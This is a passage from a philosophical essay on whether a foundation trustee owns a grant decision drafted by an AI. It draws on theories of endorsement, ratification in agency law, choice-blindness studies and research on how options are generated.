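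But Valéry's chooser has many things to choose from, while Ana has one draft. If the AI discarded other drafts first, it did some of the choosing as well as the combining. Dennett's generator produces individual considerations, such as "the clinic's director is about to retire", rather than complete courses of action. In Ana's case, the AI has already weighed the considerations behind the draft. Dennett's model therefore supports the claim that she can own a decision built from material she didn't originate, but most strongly when she does most of the sorting herself.

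Strawson (2003), in *Mental ballistics*, took the point about unbidden thoughts much further, arguing that very little thinking is something people do. They can set their minds to a problem, concentrate or try to clear their heads, but after that they are "waiting for content to come to mind". Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, quotes his example of knowing he has to go to Charing Cross and then finding himself thinking about the best way to travel. If Strawson is right, Ana doesn't produce her own ideas for grants in any stronger sense than she produces the AI's, because in both cases she asks a question and an idea turns up.

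Strawson says the same about judgements and decisions, so his argument helps the ratification view less than it seems to. When Ana reads the draft, her conviction that the clinic deserves the money also just comes to her. Nobody can therefore use his argument to dismiss the origin of options and then treat choosing as something people really do.

Seli objects that Strawson demands too much control. Strawson denies that a thought is an action if people can bring it about only by doing something else first, such as concentrating. Seli replies that people lack direct control even over the few mental acts that Strawson accepts. He also doubts that Strawson's experience of waiting for thoughts is good evidence, since beliefs can alter how much control people feel. In one experiment he cites, people who had read essays against free will showed a weaker sign of feeling in control of their actions.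 Seli would say that if I decide to choose a dinner and then think of pasta, the thought matches what I set out to do, which gives me some claim to it.

If Ana asked the AI for a health grant, she has the kind of indirect control that Seli describes. His defence of people's claim to their own thoughts therefore also supports some claim to what an AI produces at their request.

### A general-purpose AI and one trained on Ana's grants

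Ana's mind might still differ from an AI in ways that matter. Her own history formed it, it changes as she learns, and she can steer what comes to mind. To test these differences, suppose the foundation could use either a general-purpose AI or one that has also been trained on every grant Ana has approved.

If ownership depends on history, the trained system should make the decision more her own. One respondent in Wei and colleagues' survey felt strong ownership of a career decision because the AI had found patterns "in my own experience and choices". Outsiders also care about history. *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* reports two studies in which 774 people in the UK judged identical paintings. They gave artists more credit and authorship when they read that the AI was personalised to the artist.

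But a record of Ana's grants differs from her history, because it includes the forty drafts she approved without opening and leaves out the grants she wanted to make but could not afford. Training an AI on someone's past work may not capture much of the person either. *PersonalBench* (2026) tested four ways of personalising AI text for 50 authors, using software that scores how similar two texts are in authorship. The AI's imitations scored between 0.484 and 0.508 for similarity to the authors they imitated, while texts by different real people scored 0.626. The test measured writing style, though, and an AI might find it easier to learn which clinics Ana favours than how she writes.

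Suppose both systems produce the same draft, word for word, and Ana examines it equally carefully. It would be odd if she owned the grant in one case and not in the other. The trained system is more likely to suggest something she will agree with, but whether she agrees still depends on her own evaluation. If it is enough that her past choices shaped the generator, some AI systems could qualify, so that history can't justify requiring the option to come from her own mind.

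People can also feel more ownership of a text while contributing less to it, if the AI's suggestions are based on their own earlier writing. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote an email without AI, a proposal with ordinary AI suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI coach called Emma. The AI offered one sentence at a time, and only when the writer asked. On a seven-point scale, felt ownership was about 1.0 point lower for the proposal and 0.85 lower for the letter than for the email, though these differences may partly reflect the different tasks. The study also allows a cleaner comparison, because half the participants received suggestions based on a sample of their earlier writing. They felt about 0.43 points more ownership than the other half, although they also took about five percentage points more of their text from the AI.

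Learning separates Ana from both systems more clearly. If a clinic she funded runs out of money, she will probably start thinking about reserves whenever she considers a grant, without anyone telling her to. The general-purpose AI won't know about the failure unless someone tells it, and the trained one will keep proposing similar clinics until someone updates it. Even an AI that learned from her vetoes would learn slowly, because a rejection doesn't show whether she disliked the clinic, the amount or the covering letter.

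This matters a good deal over ten years of grants but less for any one of them, because what a generator learns later doesn't change who owns the current decision. A person who could no longer form new memories, for example, could still make a decision that expressed her values.

The remaining difference is that Ana can steer her own thinking. Alfred Mele, whose model of decision resembles Dennett's, has pointed out that people can try to make something come to mind, even though they can't choose the thought in advance. If Ana is stuck on clinics, she can picture the streets around the foundation's office, remember the school on the corner and start thinking about that instead. She can steer either AI in much the same way if it takes instructions. She might even find the general-purpose system easier to steer, since the other would tend to return to what she used to fund. In her actual arrangement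 she can steer neither, so this difference comes from how the foundation set up the software, regardless of how the AI was trained.

A person can own some decisions without having steered the thoughts that led to them. Someone who sees a child fall into a pond and jumps in didn't choose to think of rescue, but the rescue is hers. Steering is valuable because it lets people correct for what their minds or tools leave out. If Ana notices that she has considered only clinics, she can look for other ideas. But if she is given a single draft to accept or reject, all she can do about the same gap is reject the draft.

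### What must come from Ana

A person can own a decision even if the option she chose came from elsewhere. Requiring the option to originate with her would rule out too many ordinary decisions, and none of the three differences justifies that requirement. She must still meet the condition of weak sourcehood, and the evaluation must really be hers. Walton's objection about unexamined standards therefore still applies. If Ana takes the draft's standard on trust, the AI has supplied the evaluation as well as the option, however long she spends checking that the clinic meets that standard. She need not have invented the standard, since people get most of their standards from others, but she must be able to judge it by other things she cares about.

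Weak sourcehood also covers less of the grant than the word "decision" suggests. Ana judged that the clinic should get $80,000 rather than $20,000, so she is the source of that difference. But her evaluation may have had nothing to do with why it got $80,000 rather than $50,000, or why the money went to a clinic rather than a school, because nobody gave her those choices.

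## Can endorsing a choice make it one's own?

If the option can come from elsewhere, Ana has to make the grant her own by what she does with the draft. Many philosophers would say she must endorse it, which means accepting it on reflection as something to stand behind. They developed this idea for desires that people find in themselves, such as a craving for a cigarette. People don't choose their cravings, just as Ana didn't choose what the AI put in its draft, yet some desires seem more truly a person's own than others.

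### Wanting to act on a desire

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, uses "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act. People also have desires about their desires. Someone who wants a particular desire to be her will has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. He compares three drug addicts, none of whom can resist the drug:

- The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it. He wants his desire to abstain to win, so he can say that the craving moves him against his will.
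- The wanton addict doesn't care which desire wins, though he may reason skilfully about how to get the drug.
- The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded.

Frankfurt holds that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will and may be morally responsible for taking it, even though he could not have done otherwise. The same would hold if someone else had deliberately made him an addict. Both people could then be fully responsible, like two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment. On this view, the AI's part in the grant need not reduce Ana's responsibility for it.

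For the decision to be her own, Ana must not only click "approve" but also want to act on the motive that moves her to do so. She might approve the draft because she cares about the patients, or because she wants to clear her inbox. If she does it to clear her inbox and wishes that weren't her motive, she resembles the unwilling addict. If she doesn't care which motive she acts on, she is a wanton when it comes to grants, even if she checks the figures carefully.

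But endorsement, for Frankfurt, requires very little thought, since he allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously. Suppose Ana approved her forty unread drafts cheerfully, because she loves letting software run the foundation. She had the will she wanted, so the habit of approving unread drafts is her own. It would be odd to add that she chose to support the clinic, because she can only endorse what she has in mind, and she was thinking only of emptying the queue.

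Frankfurt's account also seems to start a regress, because a second-order volition is itself a desire and might need a third-order one to endorse it, and so on. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), he compared making up one's mind to checking a sum. Someone who has checked it and is confident in the answer can reasonably stop, because she expects further checking to give the same result. A person is wholehearted when she commits herself without reservation and has no unresolved conflict about where she stands.

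To endorse the draft wholeheartedly, Ana would have to examine it until she expected that another look wouldn't change anything. If she thinks the clinic should get $50,000, she can wholeheartedly prefer $80,000 to $20,000, but she can't wholeheartedly support $80,000 as the right amount.

### Judging that the grant is worth making

Gary Watson distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. In *Free Agency* (1975), he describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, despite seeing nothing good in it. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would set out, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as those of a good and defensible life. She acts freely when her judgement of what is most worth doing determines what she does.

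Watson also objects that people usually begin by asking which course of action is best, not which of their desires they want to act on, and that they often come to value something they had never wanted before. Both points apply to Ana, who is considering a proposal to fund a clinic she had never thought of funding. Watson would require her to judge that making the grant is the best course, all things considered, and to approve it because of that judgement. He warns that a desire can influence someone's judgement for as long as it lasts. If a moving covering letter persuades Ana on Friday, she should check whether she still agrees on Monday.

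Gerald Dworkin put more weight on how people come to accept their desires. In *Autonomy and Behavior Control* (1976), he held that an autonomous person identifies with her motives and has come to do so independently, for example without being manipulated or deceived. He later described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and accept them or try to change them. Ana must therefore ask why the clinic appeals to her and whether she is content to be someone who gives for that reason. If the AI left out a warning that the clinic could not spend more than $50,000, her acceptance would not be independent, however long she reflected.

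Dworkin's condition fills a gap that Watson found in Frankfurt's account and admitted in his own. In his introduction to a 1982 collection of essays on free will, Watson asks whether the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might have exactly the wills they want. The same could be true of Ana if approving drafts has shifted her values in the way Buijsman and his colleagues describe. The condition would count against her approval if the AI had misled her, but it is harder to apply if the AI was honest and she was merely impressionable.

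### Did Ana do anything?

David Velleman raised a different worry in *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992). In the usual philosophical account of action, desires and beliefs cause an intention, which causes a bodily movement. Velleman objected that "no person" does anything in this account, because the agent is only the place where these events happen. Adding second-order desires or values doesn't obviously help, since they are also states that cause events.

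His example is a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The conversation turns into a quarrel, and the man says things that end the friendship. Later he realises that old grievances had built up into a resolution to break with his friend, and that this resolution had determined what he said. His own motives caused the break, but he doesn't feel that he decided on it.

Something similar could happen to Ana, who has always liked clinics and, on reflection, is glad that she does. She sees the word "clinic" in the first line and presses "approve" before reading the second. A desire she endorses and a value she holds caused her approval, but it is hard to find a point at which she decided anything.

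Velleman answers that the agent's role is played by the desire to act in accordance with reasons, a motive nobody can disown while still deciding. When Ana weighs the case for the clinic against the case for repeating last year's grant, this desire adds its force to whichever side has the better reasons, so she must let that comparison settle what she does. One objection is that this desire is just another mental state, no more Ana than her liking for clinics is. Michael Bratman identifies the agent with a person's lasting policies about what to count as a reason, an idea more relevant to approval given in advance. But Velleman's example still shows that having the right attitudes isn't enough if Ana never uses them to decide.

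### How the law treats ratification

Lawyers have a more developed theory of how people can adopt someone else's act. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law on acting for others, defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". Ratification gives the act the same effect as if the person who did it had been authorised.

Ana doesn't ratify anything in this strict sense, because she approves the grant before anyone makes it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) also describes agency as a relationship between persons who both agree to it, which an AI system can't straightforwardly enter. But courts have had to work out when later approval is enough to make someone else's act count as one's own, and they have met some of the same difficulties as the philosophers.

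Suppose an employee of the foundation promises the clinic $80,000 on 1 March without authority, and the board ratifies the promise on 1 April. The foundation's obligation then dates from 1 March. In *Ratification*, DeMott explains the doctrine by the consent of the principal (the person or body for whom the agent acts) and fairness to third parties. The board consents to the consequences of the promise the employee made in March. If the obligation began only in April, the board would in effect be making a new promise.

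But backdating gives the board an advantage. The board can spend March looking for a better clinic while this one, believing it has the money, turns other donors away. American law therefore lets the clinic withdraw before the board ratifies, though English law doesn't. Backdating also has a limit that matters for ownership. It makes the promise count as the board's from March, even though the board made no decision then.

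Ratification normally requires knowledge of the material facts because it rests on assent, and people can't assent to what they don't know about. The Restatement's rules on consent to an agent's conflicts of interest also require disclosure of material facts, which they describe as facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgement.

The assent must also concern the particular act. DeMott describes a Colorado case in which a lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client later recovered $25,000 from the state bar's client protection fund, and the insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by doing so. The court refused to treat this as clear ratification without further facts, since nothing the client had signed said that taking the fund's money would approve the settlement. Likewise, Ana's click doesn't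 show that she assented to a clause she didn't know was there.

Courts only sometimes let people rely on their own ignorance. Justia's *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services* (2018) summarises a ruling that a marketing company had not ratified a contractor's illegal text messages, because it neither knew about them nor had reason to investigate. But the rule doesn't protect someone who ratifies knowing that she lacks the facts, because she has taken the risk. Ana took that risk when she approved forty drafts without reading them, so by the law's reasoning she would be bound by them.

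Even silence can sometimes ratify an act. JD Supra reports a 2019 ruling that a jury could find that USA Funds had ratified debt collectors' calling practices. The company had stayed silent and kept the benefits while knowing at least enough that a reasonable person would have investigated further. Yet the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* (2025), a model jury instruction, calls for a "conscious and affirmative decision to approve". The two are hard to reconcile if ratification is only reflective acceptance, but they make more sense if courts also want to stop people from profiting from conduct they chose not to investigate.

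The rule that a principal must ratify the whole transaction also rests on more than consent. If only consent mattered, DeMott points out, principals could ratify just the parts they liked. Most legal systems forbid this because the other party would end up with terms it had never accepted. The same reasoning applies to how the agent secured the deal. If the employee won the clinic's agreement by misrepresenting the terms, the foundation can't keep the agreement and disown the misrepresentation.

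The clinic can therefore hold the foundation to the entire grant, but this doesn't show that Ana endorses every part of it. American law makes a similar distinction. If an agent lends out the principal's money without authority and the borrower goes bankrupt, the principal can claim repayment from the borrower without giving up her claim against the agent. She accepts the loan to avoid a loss, without necessarily approving of what the agent did. Ana may likewise accept $80,000 because she thinks $20,000 would be worse.

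### Defending a choice one did not make

Asking Ana to defend the grant seems to be an unreliable test of whether her endorsement makes the decision hers, even if she gives sincere reasons without hesitating. The evidence comes from an experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in *Science* in 2005.

In one experiment, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. Some participants had two seconds to look, some had five, and others had as long as they liked. On some trials, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. On three trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead.

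Participants noticed the swap at the time in 13% of the 354 manipulated trials. Even with unlimited time and less similar faces, the figure was no higher than 27%. When the researchers included people who said afterwards that they had suspected something, the total across all conditions was at most 26%. Many of the others explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down, and some mentioned details that only that face had, such as earrings. Their explanations were about as confident, detailed and emotional as those they gave for their real choices. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

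These people were sincere, but sincerity didn't show that they had made the choice. Ana could defend the grant next month just as fluently if a fault in the software had swapped one clinic for another. But the stakes in the experiment were trivial, and people may remember an $80,000 grant better than a face they saw for a few seconds.

A defender of endorsement can reply that the participants were wrong about what they had chosen, whereas endorsement concerns what someone supports now. Johansson and colleagues found some support for this in 2014, when people who had accepted a swapped face became more likely to choose it if they saw the same pair again. Defending the face seems to have helped create a preference for it. Similarly, if Ana reads the wrong clinic's file, compares it with the alternative and decides to keep that grant, she has adopted it, even if she wrongly remembers picking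 it originally.

The reply works for Ana because she makes a fresh comparison. The participants were asked only to explain a choice they believed they had already made, so they had no reason to reconsider it. A fluent defence is better evidence of endorsement if the person would have changed their mind on learning something important. For instance, Ana could say what in the clinic's accounts would have made her reject the grant.

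### Must Ana share the AI's reasons?

Ana may approve the AI's recommendation for a different reason than the AI's. The AI may recommend the clinic because it treats the most patients per dollar, while Ana approves because it is the only one in the city that takes people without insurance.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated these two kinds of agreement. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and used the answers to assign three AI advisors to each person. Participants then read the advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. In one, they had to choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For someone who valued friendship above achievement, the replies were as follows:

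| Advisor matches the person's | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It will strengthen your reputation |
| Reasons only | Stay at home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself |

When participants chose which advisor they would ask about such a dilemma, 40% of their choices went to the one that shared only their reasons, 31% to the one that matched both their reasons and their decision, and 29% to the one that matched only their decision. Sharing the person's reasons made no detectable difference between the two advisors that recommended the favoured decision, so the result doesn't mean that participants simply cared more about reasons. They may have liked hearing a case for the other decision in terms they accepted.

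Participants' preferences changed when they considered giving the same advisors new tasks. The gap between the advisor that matched both and the one that matched only their reasons shifted by 12.9 percentage points in favour of the first, though no advisor was a clear favourite. Participants rejected all three advisors in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about drafting a message that they could edit, and 38% of choices about acting on their behalf. The drafting tasks involved different situations, so the 27% figure is harder to compare with the others.

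Park and colleagues measured which advisor people wanted, not whether a decision people approved felt like their own or was their own. They also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking how that person would decide. So their results can't settle whether Ana must share the AI's reasons, but the distinction they tested is still useful.

Ana can make the decision her own without sharing the AI's reasons. Two trustees can vote for the same grant for different reasons, and the vote is no less each trustee's own. If Ana has her own reason and would reject the grant without it, her approval expresses her values even if she thinks the AI's argument is poor. Agreeing with the AI's reasons can be weaker evidence that a decision is one's own than having different reasons, because people sometimes repeat an AI's arguments without judging them, as analysts did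 in one experiment.

The AI's reasons can still matter to Ana because they can help her understand the grant. If the AI chose the clinic because it treats the most patients per dollar, the draft may include a target that pushes doctors towards short appointments. Ana should know about that target before she approves the grant, even if her own reasons for supporting the clinic are different.

### When a whole society approves

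Societies also approve decisions that others have drafted. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines an AI called Landru that writes better laws than politicians do and responds more closely to what citizens want. Politicians first copy its proposals, and citizens eventually vote in a referendum to let it make every policy decision automatically.

Slater thinks this arrangement lacks what he calls authorisation, though he argues that people should welcome it if good results and responsiveness were all that mattered in government. If an assistant orders new furniture without asking, the employer can reasonably feel wronged even if she would have ordered the same furniture. If she had given the assistant wide permission, he would not have wronged her, but she still would not have made the decision. Slater holds that a society, likewise, is autonomous only if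 it authorises certain important decisions itself.

Slater doesn't think citizens must draft their own laws. He accepts that an AI or a randomly selected assembly could write a proposal if the public then voted on it, as in Ireland, where a citizens' assembly set the question for a referendum on abortion. The voters would be roughly in Ana's position, so Slater's argument supports the view that people can make a decision their own by approving a proposal they didn't write, on two conditions. They must authorise decisions regularly, because autonomy depends on how a society runs its affairs over time, and they must have enough information about what they are approving.

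The first condition doesn't specify how directly or how often people must vote. Slater counts voting for representatives as authorisation, although representatives pass many laws that their voters never consider. Landru's supporters could ask why a vote every few years on whether to keep it would be any worse. Slater mentions two extremes, a vote every fifty years and compulsory voting on every detail, but doesn't say where between them authorisation begins.

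The second condition leads Slater to demand explainable AI, meaning systems that can show how they reached their conclusions. He allows that only some people need to understand the explanation, if they can pass it on. But voters who approve a policy rarely all have the same reasons. If Ana can own a grant without sharing the AI's reasons, citizens should be able to authorise a law without sharing Landru's. They need to know what the law would do and how it compares with the alternatives, which they might learn from independent experts. An account of how Landru reached its proposal would still help them find out what it had traded away. Someone might vote for a new hospital because her town needs one, but she would want to know if Landru had chosen the site to raise the price of nearby land.

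## What is lost when someone else thinks of the options?

Ana can examine the draft, find her own reason for the grant and stand behind it, but only after the AI has picked the subject. If she had started without a draft, she would have had to ask what the foundation's money is for, whom the foundation has neglected, and whether to fund clinics this year at all. Some philosophers think that people become who they are partly by answering such questions. If they are right, Ana may lose something even when the grant is excellent and her approval is sincere.

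### Principles, words and commitments

Christine Korsgaard starts from the fact that people notice their own impulses. A frightened person, unlike an animal running by instinct, can notice her urge to run and ask whether she should. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argues that the person can answer only by using a principle, a rule for acting in any case of that kind. The principle must be her own, because reason has no ground for accepting one from outside. By choosing on such principles, the person makes herself a single agent, which Korsgaard calls self-constitution. In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (2008), Korsgaard holds that an action is a person's own, or attributable to her, if it comes from her as a whole and not from some force working on or in her.

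People have to keep making themselves into unified agents for as long as they live. *Book Review. Self-Constitution* (Chappell, 2010) retells Korsgaard's example of Jeremy, a student who is always halfway through one thing when something else catches his attention. Korsgaard calls a person who acts on every passing whim "a mere heap, of unrelated impulses".

An AI's draft need not be a problem on this account, because Ana can treat it like the urge to run and ask whether to act on it. The bigger worry is that she may adopt the draft's principle without examining it, as Walton's recruiter did with the definition of a "high performer". She could also go wrong over a series of drafts. If the AI proposes a clinic in March, a choir in May and a sports hall in June, she might find each case convincing and approve all three without having any policy. She would then resemble Jeremy, even though she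 had reasons for each approval. Chappell doubts that a rational life must always be so unified, since values can really conflict. A trustee may have good reasons to fund both clinics and choirs, but she should have some idea of why she funds both.

Charles Taylor thought that much of this work is finding the right words. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* traces his idea of "strong evaluation" to a 1976 essay. In weak evaluation, people compare options by how much they want them, as when choosing between two cakes. In strong evaluation, they judge the wants themselves as generous or petty, brave or cowardly. Taylor argued that people often begin with only a vague sense that something matters, and that putting it into words partly shapes what they value. Ana might first describe her concern for the clinic's patients as pity, and later as a belief that nobody should go untreated for lack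 of money. The second description would probably lead her to look for different grants. If the AI's covering letter has already called the grant "efficient", she may never look for her own way to describe what matters to her.

In *Hard Choices*, Ruth Chang (2017) asks what people can do when each option is better in some respects and neither is better overall. Suppose Ana thinks this about the clinic and a school. If they were exactly equal, a small improvement to the clinic, such as one more nurse, would make it the better choice. But Ana may judge that the clinic wouldn't be better even with the extra nurse. Chang calls such options "on a par".

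A person in this position can commit herself to a feature of one option, such as the intellectual excitement of a career in philosophy. Chang holds that the commitment itself creates a new reason to choose that option. She can also drift into whatever is easiest, which is rational too, but then she doesn't put herself behind the choice. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) reports Chang's view that machines cannot make such commitments for people.

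The idea that people can create reasons by an act of will is odd. Chang limits this power to cases where the other reasons are on a par, so nobody can will themselves a reason to commit murder. The limit makes the power less alarming but doesn't prove that it exists. A sceptic could say that Ana would simply pick the school and feel loyal to it afterwards, though even then she would have done the picking.

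If the AI gives Ana a single draft, she never faces the choice between the clinic and the school, because the AI has already made it. Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that current AI design makes no room for hard choices and that machines should learn to recognise them. Under that proposal, the AI would show Ana both options. Chang doesn't require people to invent their own options, and someone who chooses between law and philosophy hasn't invented either career.

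### An argument for finding one's own options

These three views suggest an argument against leaving the options to an AI:

1. People make themselves the agents they are partly by working out what they value and which principles to act on.
2. They do some of this work while looking for options, because they have to decide what would count as a good one.
3. If an AI supplies the options, the person does not do that part of the work.
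4. So a person who leaves the options to an AI gives up part of the work of making herself an agent.

The conclusion is modest, since even if it is true, the grant may still be Ana's own decision. The second premise needs the most support, because Korsgaard, Taylor and Chang write mainly about how people judge and choose. Whether people do anything similar while they look for options is partly an empirical question.

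### How options come to mind

Psychologists long neglected this question because they usually gave participants the options. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, explain that providing the options gives researchers more control over an experiment but makes it unlike ordinary life, where someone who misses a train has to work out for herself how she could spend the next hour.

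Kalis and her colleagues define an option as a mental representation of something a person might do to reach a goal. By this definition, funding the school is not an option for Ana until she thinks of it, even if the foundation's rules allow it. They point out that people don't always start with a goal. Someone with an unexpected free day may see the film listings in a newspaper and only then want to go to the cinema. In *Option generation in decision-making research*, Kolodny (2013) replied that they had defined option generation but had not explained how people do it.

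*Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which a person first calls to mind some of the possible actions. The chance that an action comes to mind depends on its "cached" value, meaning how good it has generally been in the past. The person then works out how good each action that came to mind would be in the present situation, and chooses on that basis.

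A simulation shows why considering only a few options can be sensible. An agent has 1,000 possible actions, and it takes one unit of time to evaluate an action and 25 to carry one out. With 1,025 units, the agent could evaluate every action and carry out the best one, or act 41 times from habit without evaluating any. When past value was an imperfect guide to present value, the agents that did best considered between 2 and 12 actions each time.

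The researchers then tested the model on people. In one experiment, participants imagined they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid seeds, moist food and anything that needed much chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, then listed every food that had come to mind.

| Share of foods rated above the middle of the scale | Foods that came to mind | Food chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable that evening | 49% | 85% |
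| Liked in general | 66% | About the same |

So what people generally liked strongly influenced which foods they thought of, while what suited the situation decided which one they chose. In another experiment, some people named the dinner they would most want and others the one they would least want. People looking for a bad dinner were over six times more likely to think of a food they liked than people looking for a good dinner were to think of one they disliked. These results rely on what participants remembered thinking, and choosing an imaginary dinner is much less serious than giving away $80,000. Still, they fit an experience many trustees would recognise, in which last year's grants come to mind first.

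This seems to undermine the second premise. If Ana first thinks of a hospice because she has always liked it, she has done no deliberating that an AI could take from her. But Morris and colleagues also suggest that people often think of a few options, evaluate them and then decide whether to look for more. A patient who has rejected steak may realise that she needs something soft but dry, and search for that. Once Ana has rejected the hospice, she has to say what was wrong with it before she can look for something better. The second premise is therefore more plausible for later rounds of searching than for the first ideas. People who always take the first acceptable idea would lose little by letting an AI supply it.

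### How a menu can decide a free choice

Whoever chooses the options can often decide the outcome without interfering with the choice. Suppose Ana would rank five possible grants in this order: the school, a food bank, the clinic, a library and a theatre. Someone who knows her ranking and wants the clinic to win can offer her the clinic, the library and the theatre. Someone who prefers the library can offer only the library and the theatre. Each time, Ana freely picks the option she likes best, and nobody lies to her or pressures her. Any grant except the theatre, which she ranks last, can be made to win by pairing it with one she ranks lower.

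This works because Ana chooses from the menu but doesn't control what is on it. As Kalis and colleagues point out, people can't act on a possibility that they don't see as an option. Nobody has to intend the result. An AI that ranks grants by patients treated per dollar will leave out the library and the theatre even if its designers value both. Menu power is weaker if whoever writes the menu misjudges Ana's preferences, or if she notices what is missing and can ask for it.

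### Losing skills and values in one area

Buijsman and colleagues warn that AI can weaken people's competence and change their values. Their concern is autonomy within a particular domain, such as medical diagnosis or, in Ana's case, making grants. People can lose autonomy in one domain while keeping it in the rest of their lives.

Competence includes knowing when to rely on a tool and when to question it. A radiologist who sees a patient breathing during a scan knows that the image will be poor. AI systems rarely give such clear signs that they are failing, and people who rely on them may also lose the skills they would need to notice the failures. Buijsman and his colleagues cite a study of consultants in which problem-solving quality was 23% lower when a language model wrote the first draft of their reports.

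They accept that people's values change and that this can be healthy, but they argue that a person must at least be able to notice a change, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about social media with help from an AI that was biased for or against it. The participants' opinions afterwards tended to follow the AI's bias. Only 10% detected the bias when it agreed with what they already thought, and 30% when it didn't. The experiment measured opinions on one subject soon after people had used the AI, so it doesn't establish the further claim that years of such use can change someone's values, though that claim is plausible.

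Buijsman and his colleagues make five main proposals for design, which the foundation could apply to Ana's work:

| Proposal | What it might mean for Ana |
|---|---|
| Warn people when the AI may be unreliable | A notice says that this clinic is unlike those in the AI's training data |
| Give the person and the AI independent tasks | Ana lists candidates before she sees the draft |
| Keep up skills through training | The trustees handle some grants without AI |
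| Add "positive friction" that makes people stop and reflect | Ana writes down what the grant is for before she can approve it |
| Adapt the AI to the person's values | The AI learns that Ana cares about people without insurance |

Buijsman and his colleagues support independent tasks with a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, in which a radiologist and an AI read the scans separately and either could send a patient for more tests. This detected cancer better than the usual two radiologists and saved work. The result is good evidence for keeping the two judgements separate, but the study did not examine whether the radiologists' decisions were more their own. They admit that the evidence for warnings and friction is still limited. Adapting the AI to Ana also has a drawback, because a system that closely fits her present values may never show her anything that would improve them.

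They also accept that some losses of autonomy are harmless. Few people mind that calculators have made them worse at mental arithmetic. If the founders had told Ana to treat as many patients as possible, finding the best clinic might be a similar task. But she is also supposed to decide what the money should achieve, and she can't hand that decision over the way people hand arithmetic to a calculator.

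### Menus made by cooks and civil servants

People have always chosen from lists that others made. A diner picks from a menu the cook wrote, and the dinner is still her choice. Ministers usually choose among a few policies that civil servants send them with a recommendation, and voters still hold the ministers responsible for the decision. So choosing from someone else's options doesn't by itself stop anyone from being an agent.

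But the comparison doesn't show that menus are harmless. An official who favours one policy can present it between two absurd ones. Experienced ministers know this, so they ask what the department left out, or consult advisers who disagree with it. Ana could ask an AI what it left out if the foundation let her, and it might answer more patiently than an official would. But a single model tends to repeat the same analysis, so asking it again is a poor substitute for consulting a second adviser. The diner can also go to another restaurant. Ana's arrangement is worse than the diner's mainly because Ana can't go elsewhere, and it would be just as bad if a human assistant had written the draft.

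Options suggested by others can also help someone discover what she values. A person who keeps thinking of steak after dental surgery would benefit from somebody else's list. Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015), in *Option generation in decision making*, note that people who see a problem too narrowly may never evaluate some promising options. If the AI showed Ana twelve candidates, including a choir for people with dementia, she might realise that she cares about loneliness as well as illness. The AI's list would then have prompted her to do what Taylor described, finding words for something she had only vaguely felt.

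Even a bad draft can help people learn what they want, since they often find out by rejecting a proposal. Ana might dislike a polished case for the clinic, ask herself why, and conclude that the city should be paying for the clinic's work. She might not have reached that principle from an empty page.

These replies show that the third premise is too strong. An AI that supplies the options can decide what matters in people's place, but it can also prompt them to decide for themselves. The argument needs a weaker premise, that people who receive finished proposals often don't work out what matters to them. This will be true of some people and some arrangements. Ana, for example, has less reason to work it out when she receives a single persuasive draft than when she receives a list of twelve options.

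### Ana with and without her own list

Suppose Ana spends half an hour listing candidates before she opens the draft. She thinks first of last year's clinic and the hospice, as Morris and colleagues would expect. The hospice has just received a large legacy, so she crosses it out and asks who has nowhere else to go. This reminds her that the school on the corner lost its nurse in the spring. By now she has worked out that she cares more about people who would otherwise get no treatment than about the total number treated.

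When she opens the draft, she sees that it uses a different standard and leaves out the school. She still can't fund the school, but the clinic takes people without insurance and could help far more of them with $80,000 than with $20,000, so she approves the grant and tells the board what she would have preferred. Her list hasn't given her any more power over this grant, but because of it she knows what the AI left out. Writing lists for forty grants would take her twenty hours, though, and some of them would contain only old favourites.

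Suppose instead that she opens the draft first. She reads the accounts, calls the clinic's director, and approves the grant because the clinic takes people without insurance. This is the same reason as before, and she would have rejected the grant otherwise, so her choice of $80,000 over $20,000 is as attributable to her as when she made the list. But she asked only about the clinic and never compared it with the school, so if the board asks why the school got nothing, she will have to think of an answer on the spot. That matters little for one grant. After ten years of working this way, though, she might be very good at checking clinics' accounts and have no view of her own about whether the foundation should fund clinics.

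## Whose words and movements does a brain implant's AI produce?

Ana can list candidates of her own before she reads the AI's draft, but some people with paralysis can't speak or type without a machine that supplies part of every sentence. Brain implants can now turn their attempts to speak or move into text, a synthetic voice or the motion of a robotic arm. The brain signal is rarely clear enough to determine every word or movement, so AI fills in the rest.

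### How an attempt to speak becomes a sentence

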